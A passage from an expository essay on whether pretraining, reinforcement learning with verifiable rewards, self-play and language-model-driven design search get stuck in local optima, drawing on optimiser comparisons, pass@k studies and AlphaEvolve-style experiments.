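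Other measurements show that a model keeps changing after its scores have mostly settled. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal activity. For most tasks, accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps in all but the smallest models. But the directions in which the classifiers found the information were still shifting at the end of training, by about 20° between successive saved copies. This angle shrank roughly in line with the learning rate, so the representations may have appeared to settle partly because of the learning-rate schedule. The team also grouped the copies by statistics of their weights, such as average size and variance, and found a last distinct change between about 94,000 and 114,000 steps.

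### Do separate runs end equally well?

Stopping training early does not necessarily make the result depend on chance. Van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty runs in which the seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the text, and models of the same size mostly ended with similar accuracy. They measured the spread mainly by accuracy, not final loss, and searched for outliers by scaling the ten runs of each size to their own standard deviation. That scaling identifies unusual runs but does not show how much runs normally vary.

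The two runs whose loss had spiked, both of the largest size, were the only ones more than two standard deviations from the average. Statistics of their weights differed from those of the other runs long before their accuracy dropped, but the team needed at least 120,000 steps of data to predict a bad result reliably.

These two runs are the most likely to have got stuck in a poor local minimum, because eight other runs of the same recipe did better. But the spikes suggest that an unstable step moved the weights out of a good region, rather than a steady descent into a poor one. Continuing the runs from before and after the spikes, with a smaller learning rate, would help distinguish the two explanations. Two of the ten runs at the largest size failed and none of the forty at smaller sizes did, which is too little evidence to say whether failures become more common as models grow.

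The other 48 runs could all have stopped at a similar distance above a much better solution. One way to look for one is to train the same network on the same data with a different optimiser.

### What a better optimiser shows

For years the standard optimiser for language models has been AdamW, which changes each weight by

w ← w − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

where m is a running average of the weight's recent slopes, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives weights with small slopes relatively larger steps, and the last term shrinks every weight slightly. AdamW rescales each weight separately, which works best when the steep directions of the loss line up with individual weights.

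Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix of the same shape, then makes that matrix approximately orthogonal, so that it acts with about equal strength in every direction. If the averaged gradient has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon changes both to about 1 through repeated matrix multiplication. In the simplest version, each round replaces a strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and almost exactly 1.

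In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of data. They tuned each optimiser by changing one setting at a time until no change helped, which is itself a local search. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers reached a given loss up to twice as fast as AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best were 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion weights and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon led on shorter runs, but two related methods, Kron and Soap, overtook it at eight times the compute-optimal data.

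Part of the earlier advantage came from a poor baseline. Several papers had used the learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing it alone made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. The recipe, as people applied it at that size, was therefore not even a local optimum.

Other comparisons also find that Muon gets more from the same data, but they differ on whether it is always the better choice. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs on small language and vision models. When the two were compared by training time, however, AdamW did better on the language models, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can cut this overhead to under 10%, and *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that Muon offers better combinations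 of compute and training time than AdamW. A 2025 benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other methods above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to the benchmark's much smaller batches, which favor methods that reduce noise.

If Muon reaches a lower loss than AdamW on the same network and data, AdamW had not reached the lowest loss available, but it may have been descending slowly rather than stuck in a local minimum. For example, the loss ½(10,000a² + b²) has a single minimum and nowhere else to get stuck, yet plain gradient descent can still have 90% of the way to go in b after 1,000 steps. An optimiser that divides each slope by the curvature reaches the minimum in one step.

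The usual measure of speed also suggests that AdamW is not trapped. Calling Muon 1.1 times as fast means that AdamW reaches the same loss with about 10% more tokens. If AdamW were trapped, its loss would level off above Muon's, and no amount of extra data would close the gap. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports a gap of 0.03 to 0.20 for models with 60 million weights, trained on 20 to 160 tokens per weight. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, doubling the data for the shortest of those runs would lower its loss by about 0.22. The fit comes from different text, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that longer training could close a gap of that size.

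Showing that AdamW was trapped in a local optimum would require a long run that stopped improving even after the team raised the learning rate again and later reduced the noise, and another optimiser that reached a much lower loss with the same network. None of these comparisons showed that pattern, but they all used models far smaller than the largest in use.

### Stopped early, at about the same height

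Pretraining best fits the first of the four endings, in which the search stops early. Runs that use the same recipe also tend to stop at about the same quality, which resembles the third ending, but the points where they stop are not optima. Premise 3 of the argument, that searches by small steps settle on local optima, therefore does not describe a typical pretraining run.

The evidence is weaker on whether a much better solution exists elsewhere in the same space of weights. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the scaling formula to runs that all used similar networks and training methods. If gradient descent missed a far better kind of solution in every run, at every size, the formula would fit just as well. The resulting extra loss would be part of the formula's constant, 1.82 in the corrected fit, which is often interpreted as the unpredictability of text itself.

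## Reinforcement learning and untried behaviour

In pretraining, the text supplies the right answer for every token, even those the model would almost never have guessed. Reinforcement learning instead makes the system more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward. It gives no direct information about what the system did not try, so the search can keep missing much better behaviour. Premise 3, that small-step searches settle on local optima, is therefore more plausible in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

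A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, an action can be a single token or a whole answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, as in mathematics or programming, and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### When every attempt fails

Many RLVR systems use a method called GRPO, which draws a group of answers to one problem and judges each answer against the rest. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula

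Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε)

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε again prevents division by zero. Aᵢ is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and each group has 16 answers. The chance that a group contains a correct answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of groups, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. On average, it takes about 63 groups before the model learns anything from the problem. The one correct answer then gets an advantage of about 3.9, which strongly reinforces it, but training may have moved on to other data long before that.

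A far better policy exists in this example, but the search has no gradient towards it. The model is on a plateau, since a different sample could still reveal how to improve.

### A good action can crowd out a better one

Even a search that samples every action can move the wrong way for a while. A softmax policy gives each action a score z(a) and a probability π(a) proportional to exp(z(a)). *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when each action has its own score, one step of the basic policy gradient method changes that score by η π(a) A(a), where η is the learning rate and the advantage A(a) is the action's reward minus the policy's average reward. Because of the factor π(a), the scores of rare actions change slowly.

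Take three actions with probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The average reward is 0.794.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in score, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.206 | 0.00206 |
| Second-best | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.00588 |
| Worst | 0.01 | 0 | −0.794 | −0.00794 |

The best action has a much larger advantage, but the second-best action's score rises about 2.9 times as fast because the policy chooses it much more often. Probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so the best action becomes less likely even though its score is rising.

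With exact gradients, the setback is temporary. As the worst action's probability approaches zero, the average reward rises above 0.8 and the second-best action's probability starts to fall. If η = 1, the best action's probability dips below 0.009, recovers, and passes one half after roughly 600 steps. The policy was never at a local optimum, although its reward barely changed for hundreds of steps.

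A real run estimates the gradient from samples, which makes recovery less certain. In 72% of groups of 16, every draw would be the second-best action, so all the rewards would be equal and GRPO would make no update. Another 13% would contain the worst action but not the best, and the update would favour the second-best. Only 15% would contain the best action, and if chance makes that action less likely, later groups will be less likely to include it.

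### What the convergence proofs assume

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, policy gradient methods reach the global optimum for softmax policies, although the gradient is close to zero for any policy that nearly always picks the same action. The proof assumes that every situation has some chance of being the starting point, and the paper leaves open what happens otherwise.

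The guarantee also requires exact gradients. Under that condition, *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) reports that the shortfall after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so halving it takes about twice as many steps. The paper also reports that the constants in this rate are poor. According to *Beyond Stationarity* (2023), one key difficulty is showing that the best action's probability stays above some positive limit throughout training. In the three-action example, this probability dips at the start.

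In these proofs, each action in each situation has its own adjustable score. A language model instead computes all its scores from shared weights, so an update that raises one score also changes others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies a very simple kind of sharing, in which the scores are weighted sums of a few features, and gives an example where the method is not guaranteed to find the best action. The proofs show that policy gradients need not get trapped, but they do not establish the same for a language model that learns from a few samples per problem.

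### Entropy collapse in language models

Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a policy's choices are. It is 0 if one action is certain, 0.69 if two are equally likely, and 0.11 for the three-action policy above. Cui and colleagues measured the average entropy per token while they trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming. Without any countermeasure, entropy fell steeply at the start of every run and then drifted towards zero. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain occurred in the first 200 steps, rising to 94% and 93% by step 800.

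Accuracy on test problems, R, followed a simple formula:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. For example, if a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, a model with an entropy of 0.7 would score about 40%, and its score could never exceed 50%, which it would reach at zero entropy. For one family of models, the researchers fitted a and b to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Three training methods gave the same curve, so switching between them would not have raised the ceiling.

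*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the decline as a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of answers that worked, so the model tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes, which narrows the set of answers to reinforce even further. Cui and colleagues show mathematically that, to a first approximation, entropy falls whenever likely actions tend to have the larger gains in score, as in the three-action example. Entropy can rise if a rare action has a high advantage. In their measurements, likely actions tended to have the larger gains throughout training.

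The fitted law does not prove that low entropy causes the plateau. Both could occur because the model has already learned most of what it can from its training problems. Cui and colleagues also warn that the pattern may not be universal, since other teams saw different entropy curves with other starting models or with training data that the model had not generated. Experiments that keep entropy high provide better evidence, and several have found that accuracy rises.

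### Does reward training add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning draws only on what the model already does, it might only make existing successes more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its expected pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

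Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 16% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models from several families. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original, or base, models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and mathematics questions called Minerva, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily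 declined.

With that many attempts, a model might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems each model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also made the trained model's output more random, to match the base model's entropy. This helped slightly at large k, but the trained model still fell behind, so low entropy explains only part of the loss.

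Another model started from the same weights but was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, a process called distillation. It beat the base model at every k, so the network could hold a much better solution than reinforcement learning had found. But distillation supplies information that the reward does not, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the search missed a better solution than that it was trapped at a local optimum.

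#### The reply from longer training

Critics of this conclusion suspected that the reinforcement learning runs had been too short or too narrow. ProRL (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps on a wide mix of tasks, using several measures to keep the model exploring. It argued that such training can add abilities, especially where the base model is weak.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave ProRL's models and their base model up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time and the base model 12%, but both solved everything within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL kept its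 lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training therefore added some solutions, mostly outside mathematics, but lost more than three times as many.

ProRL's progress also levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued from that point with 512 answers per problem. The model's mathematics scores started to rise again, while a continued run with the original 16 answers got worse. Changing the procedure therefore allowed a stalled search to improve again, as longer jumps did in the row of eleven positions.

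Finding a rare success takes as many samples in one large group as in several small ones. If each sample has a 0.001 chance of success, a group of 512 has a 40% chance of containing a success, and so do 32 groups of 16 taken together. Liu and colleagues explain the improvement differently. When a group earns a positive reward overall, the update makes the sampled correct answers more likely, partly at the expense of everything the model did not sample, which may include other correct answers. Larger groups leave out fewer correct answers. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, small groups made some correct tokens less likely, but very large groups did not. The model's higher scores don't settle the dispute over new abilities, because they could come from solving familiar problems more reliably.

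#### Training only on unsolved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new, because most updates in ordinary training come from problems that can no longer improve this measure. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can raise pass@1, but it also narrows the range of answers the model gives.

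To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The model would have learned nothing from these groups under GRPO. They instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of the group, which shifted probability from those answers to ones the model had not yet tried. On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's level. Training only on problems the model could already solve tended to lower pass@256, with larger falls for easier problems.

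They also followed 265 problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, ordinary RLVR had solved 70 of them at least once. Many of these gains could be luck. If a problem's true success rate has not changed and two sets of 256 attempts contain one success between them, that success will be in the later set half the time. Five successes would all be in the later set only about 3% of the time, and only 3 of the 70 problems had at least five. At the end of training, the model had again gained 3 problems by this standard. It had also lost 32 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, counting only those the base model had solved at least five times.

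These counts support the claim that gains and losses happen together, but only a few gains are well supported. The experiment with unsolved problems is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, although each result comes from a single training run on one set of problems.

#### When the base model has room to improve

Some experiments find larger gains when the model starts with little skill at the task. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model to solve mazes from images. The base model never solved a maze with two turns in 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of such mazes. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the training data at each stage. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement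 and the new tasks were difficult for the model but not too difficult.

Earlier training on worked solutions may also leave reinforcement learning little room to improve the model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) skipped this stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32. A test with 32 attempts is much weaker than one with thousands, because the base model could still catch up when given more attempts.

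*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds new abilities by improving simpler steps that the model can already do. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right a quarter of the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 59% of the time, even if it never did so during training.

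The example also shows why the two camps can disagree about what counts as new. As Wu and colleagues point out, a softmax normally gives every possible answer some probability. A "new" solution therefore has to be one that has gone from practically unavailable to available within some number of attempts. By that definition, the evidence shows that RLVR can add abilities, but that common recipes mostly make existing successes more reliable and lose some of the rarer ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is consistent with this, as it found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Most of the models studied in this dispute have between 1 and 32 billion weights, and the balance between adding abilities and strengthening existing ones may differ in the much larger runs that companies do not publish.

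### Self-play in Go

In board games, reinforcement learning has found strategies that its designers did not have. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated a world champion at Go in 2016, first learned from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, used no human games, and beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. Human games give a learner a good start, but imitating them can also keep its play close to human play.

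Self-play avoids the problem of every attempt getting the same reward. Two copies of the same program each win about half their games, so a group of 16 results is almost never all wins or all losses, and the opponent improves along with the learner. AlphaGo Zero also searched through possible moves before choosing one, which gave the network better moves to learn from than the moves it would have picked without this search. A language model has neither advantage on a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts.

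But self-play covers only the positions the players choose to enter. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an attacker to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program. The attacker learned to set up a ring of connected stones, called a cyclic group, and KataGo failed to recognise the danger until too late. Look-ahead helped KataGo very little. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without look-ahead, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

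KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions. The original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against the retrained network without search, and none of 400 with search. After the researchers trained the attacker further, it learned to beat the new network too. It still used a cyclic attack, but formed the ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

KataGo's earlier weights were probably not at a local optimum for playing Go well, because retraining fixed the original weakness. More likely, self-play rarely produced positions that exposed the weakness, so the network got little training on them. If so, more of the same self-play would have helped little, and the program's high score against copies of itself did not reveal the problem.

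### Ways to widen exploration, and what they cost

An entropy bonus adds τH to the reward, where a larger τ rewards variety more. With τ = 0.1 in the three-action example, the best action's score rises and the second-best action's score falls from the first step. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with such a bonus, no action's probability shrinks to zero. But the bonus also keeps the policy from always choosing the best action. With τ = 0.1, it ends up choosing that action 88% of the time and earns an average of 0.976 instead of 1. Developers can lower τ later in training to recover most of the difference.

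The bonus does much more harm in language models. A model chooses from many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense in a given place, and an answer may be a thousand tokens long. If the bonus raised the chance of picking a nonsense token to 0.1% at each position, 63% of thousand-token answers would contain at least one. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty to this combination of many options and long answers, and applies the bonus only to selected tokens. Sampling more randomly during training is another simple remedy, but it only delays the collapse, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

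Cui and colleagues either leave the few tokens that reduce entropy most out of the update or penalise large changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for an open-source training library, reports that the penalty raised a 32-billion-weight model's average accuracy from 45.8% with plain GRPO to 52.2%, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 21.8% to 36.8%. A 7-billion-weight model gained only 2 points on average. These results suggest that the plain GRPO runs had levelled off below what the same networks could reach.

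A curriculum chooses problems to match what the learner can currently do. Cai and colleagues gave each problem up to 256 attempts with each of three seeds and sorted the problems by how soon a correct answer appeared. A stronger model then wrote solutions for 20 problems near or just beyond the learner's limit, and the learner studied these before returning to reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the base models, while after ordinary RLVR it was 0.5 points below. The method needs hundreds of attempts per problem to choose the training data. It also relies on a teacher, so some of the gain is distillation, and a developer with the strongest available model may have no better teacher.

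Chen and colleagues trained their model without a teacher. Their full method gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves and ignores those it solves in at least half of its attempts. On a set of olympiad problems, it kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, whereas a plain policy gradient method lowered it to 68.7%. But with one attempt it scored 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. A developer who wants one reliable answer may reasonably prefer GRPO, even if it misses some rare solutions.

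For games, a league widens the range of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only against its latest version can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting harder to beat. A league keeps past versions as opponents, so the learner has to do well against all of them. AlphaStar's league for StarCraft also included agents whose only task was to find weaknesses in the main ones, much as the attacker did with KataGo. Every extra opponent uses computing power that could have trained the main player, and the league can expose only the weaknesses its members find.

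## Language models that propose design changes

Gradient descent and reinforcement learning adjust a model's weights. Engineers now also use language models to search for better programs, including the programs that train other language models. The language model writes the candidate programs, so they draw on its extensive knowledge of published code and research.

The claim that intelligent search avoids local optima is based on this knowledge. Suppose a deeper network scores worse at the current learning rate, and a lower learning rate scores worse at the current depth, but making both changes improves the score. A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stop at the current design. Someone who knows that deeper networks often need a lower learning rate would make both changes at once, and the current design is not a local optimum for a search that allows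 this combined change.

Knowledge can also make a search worse. Write q(y | x) for the probability that the proposer suggests design y when the current design is x. The chance that one proposal brings an improvement is

p(x) = Σ q(y | x), summed over every y with f(y) > f(x)

and a search that keeps only improvements waits 1/p(x) proposals, on average, for the next one. Knowledge raises p(x) when it points towards better designs, but when it points away from them, p(x) can fall almost to zero. With p(x) = 0.001 and a budget of a hundred proposals, the search has a 90% chance of finding nothing. It will then look trapped, although a single permitted change would improve the design.

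### AlphaEvolve's store of programs

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025 and has mostly applied in public to open problems in mathematics. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, describe how it works. For each problem, a person writes an evaluator, a program that turns any solution into a score, and supplies a first program and some advice. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

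1. Pick a parent program from a store of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from the task description, the chosen programs and their scores.
3. Ask a language model for edits to the parent. Each edit names a passage of code and gives its replacement.
4. Apply the edits, run the resulting child program and score its output.
5. Add the child to the store. When the store is full, delete programs that rank low on measures such as score or variety.

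The store protects the search against premature convergence. It builds on MAP-Elites, so a weaker program can survive if it differs enough from the stronger ones. OpenEvolve, an open-source version, also divides its store into islands, which are populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. If one island converges on a poor approach, the others can continue to evolve different ones.

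One of the test problems is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human packing had a sum of 2.634, and AlphaEvolve found a symmetric one with 2.63586. Wang and colleagues later used a much smaller language model to find an asymmetric packing with a sum of 2.63598. AlphaEvolve's packing was therefore not optimal, although its sum was less than 0.01% below theirs.

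AlphaEvolve left more room for improvement when it tried to pack eleven hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The best human packing needed an outer hexagon with a side of 3.9434, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to 3.9301. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) then found two better packings. One has a different structure and a side of 3.9269. The other closely resembles AlphaEvolve's packing but has a side of 3.9245. AlphaEvolve had achieved about 70% of the reduction from the human record to 3.9245.

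Kravatskiy and colleagues got their result by combining a language model with basin-hopping, an old method for escaping local optima. They asked the model for three small functions rather than a program that outputs a finished packing. The functions create a starting arrangement, improve an arrangement locally, and shake it with a given strength. A fixed procedure creates and improves ten starting arrangements, keeps the best one, and then alternates between shaking and improving it. The shaking strength falls in eleven stages from 100 to 0.001, then returns to 100 for the next round. The procedure accepts a result only if it is at least as good as the current best.

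With the same evolutionary settings and time limits, ordinary evolved programs reached only 3.9296, so the scheduled jumps probably account for the better result. Conventional optimisation software had already reached 3.9249 without a language model. Better packings than AlphaEvolve's therefore existed, even among those with a similar structure. AlphaEvolve's packing may have been a true local optimum, since the slightest movement of one hexagon can cause an overlap, or the search may have stopped early. A longer run of the original system could help show which, but DeepMind has not released the system.

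The jumps did not always lead to a better result. On a problem about the shape of functions, where higher scores are better, ImprovEvolve reached 0.9512 from its own starting points, below the 0.96102 that AlphaEvolve had reached. After a person edited the evolved program to start from AlphaEvolve's solution, it improved that solution to 0.96258.

### Five minutes of training per idea

Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, applies a simpler search to training code. A language model agent edits the file that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise reverts it. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions. Better predictions need fewer bits, so a lower score is better.

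This method keeps one current best candidate, replaces it only with a better one, and has no archive. The agent could in principle reach any design in one step because it may rewrite the whole file, but the designs it reaches in practice depend on which rewrites the language model is likely to propose.

### Three hundred edits with no score

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied this question without using a score to select programs. They gave a language model a short program and asked for a changed version, then a changed version of that, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, so any loss of variety had to come from the model or the prompt.

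The programs controlled a simulated agent on a grid. In one program, the agent turns left if a wall is ahead and otherwise moves forward, then keeps turning right until it faces a resource. To separate deep changes from shallow ones, the researchers also recorded each program's structure, with the details blanked out. Swapping "left" for "right" makes a new program with the same structure, while adding a loop changes the structure too.

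They ran 150 chains, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, so more than 93% of its changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, kept finding new ones. The researchers then repeated four of the wordings 30 times each.

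| Source of the changes | Different programs in 300 steps | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of a part | about 270 | about 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. The prompt showed the model only the current program, so if the model tended to turn program A into B and B into A, nothing in the prompt could break the cycle. A system that lists earlier attempts might avoid this. Some prompt wordings asked for small changes, which partly explains the lack of new structures. Still, most chains stayed near their starting program, even though a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

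The choice of model mattered as much as the wording. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. The two models tested both with and without reasoning explored more with it. These comparisons used one chain per model and wording, so they are less reliable than the repeated runs.

Gurkan and colleagues used one tiny programming language and did not measure what the programs did. Selection might also counter a model's tendency to produce similar programs, since an unusual program can score well. However, Gurkan and colleagues cite an analysis of LLaMEA, a system that does select by score, in which separate runs still tended to end with similar structures. Their own results are good evidence that a language model can explore less than blind mutation, so developers should check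 whether this happens with their own model and prompt.

### Agents against older methods

Autoresearch allows a direct comparison between language models and the methods that engineers already used to tune training settings. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods. Each had 24 hours of training time, enough for about 300 five-minute trials, and was repeated with three seeds. Most methods could change only 14 settings, such as network depth, batch size and several learning rates, but one version of the agent could rewrite the whole training file.

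| Method | What it could change | Average best score (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting file | – | 0.991 |
| Agent (27-billion-weight model) | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent (27-billion-weight model) | whole file | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | whole file | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

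TPE sorts past trials into good and bad groups, then tries settings that are much more typical of the good group. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution around a central point. As scores come in, it moves the distribution, changes its width and stretches it in directions that have worked. Neither method contains any knowledge about neural networks.

The agent that chose the 14 settings did worse than random search, and its small steps help to explain why. The researchers rescaled each of the 13 numerical settings to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between consecutive trials. The average was 0.057 for the agent, 0.413 for TPE and 1.382 for random search. The agent's average step was equivalent to moving one setting by about 6% of its range. Small steps had a benefit, since only 1% of the agent's trials ran out of memory, compared with 11% for TPE and 56% for random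 search. But the agent stayed near the starting file for the whole 24 hours, and that file was far from the best available.

This result comes from a medium-sized open model, Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode switched off. Ferreira and colleagues did not report results for the strongest models in that role, so those models may not take such tiny steps. They did give Claude Opus 4.6 the whole file to edit, and it roughly tied with TPE. The two differed by 0.0002, much less than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.0027 for the agent and 0.0019 for TPE. The comparison also slightly favours the agents, because the 24 hours did not include the time the language models spent writing proposals.

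So a capable model that could make almost any change did no better than TPE, a statistical method that could adjust 14 settings. We can't tell whether the agent was trapped in a local optimum, because nobody ran it for longer. But the result counts against the idea that understanding the code is enough to find the best design. The test covered one small model and very short training runs, which made hundreds of trials practical. If each trial took a month, TPE would have little data to learn from, and prior knowledge would matter much more.

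#### Knowledge and bookkeeping together

The best result came from a hybrid, Centaur, in which CMA-ES runs the search and a language model makes about 30% of the proposals. On those turns, the model receives the centre, width and shape of the cloud along with recent results, and it may replace the settings that CMA-ES proposes. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 texts and full-length attention in every layer. The model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to short-range attention, which saves memory. These settings gave a new best score for that run.

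In the run that the researchers examined closely, the language model made 32% of the proposals but 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were not more likely than the others to improve the score. It may have helped mainly by steering CMA-ES, which learns from every trial, including those the model proposed. Scores from CMA-ES alone ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829 across seeds, and the hybrid's scores varied much less. Giving the model too much control undid most of the search's progress. The average score worsened from 0.9746 when Qwen3.5-27B made half of the proposals to 0.9902, close to the starting score, when it made 80% of them.

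Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, combined the two kinds of search differently. Their language model proposes and refines candidates, and a statistical model predicts each candidate's score and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The system uses both numbers to decide what to test. Suppose it ranks candidates by predicted gain plus twice the uncertainty. A candidate with a predicted gain of 0.003 and an uncertainty of 0.001 gets 0.005, and one with a gain of 0.001 and an uncertainty of 0.004 gets 0.009. The system tests the second candidate despite its lower predicted gain, because it might turn out to be much better.

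On autoresearch, combining the language model with statistical search reduced bits per byte about 2.4 times as much as the language model did alone from the same starting point. In a molecule design test, the combination beat the language model alone by 62% and statistical search alone by 63%. The two methods seem to have different weaknesses. Statistical search can only test designs it is given, and the language model's judgment of which designs are plausible is a poor guide to which will score well.

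### The change the agent never tried

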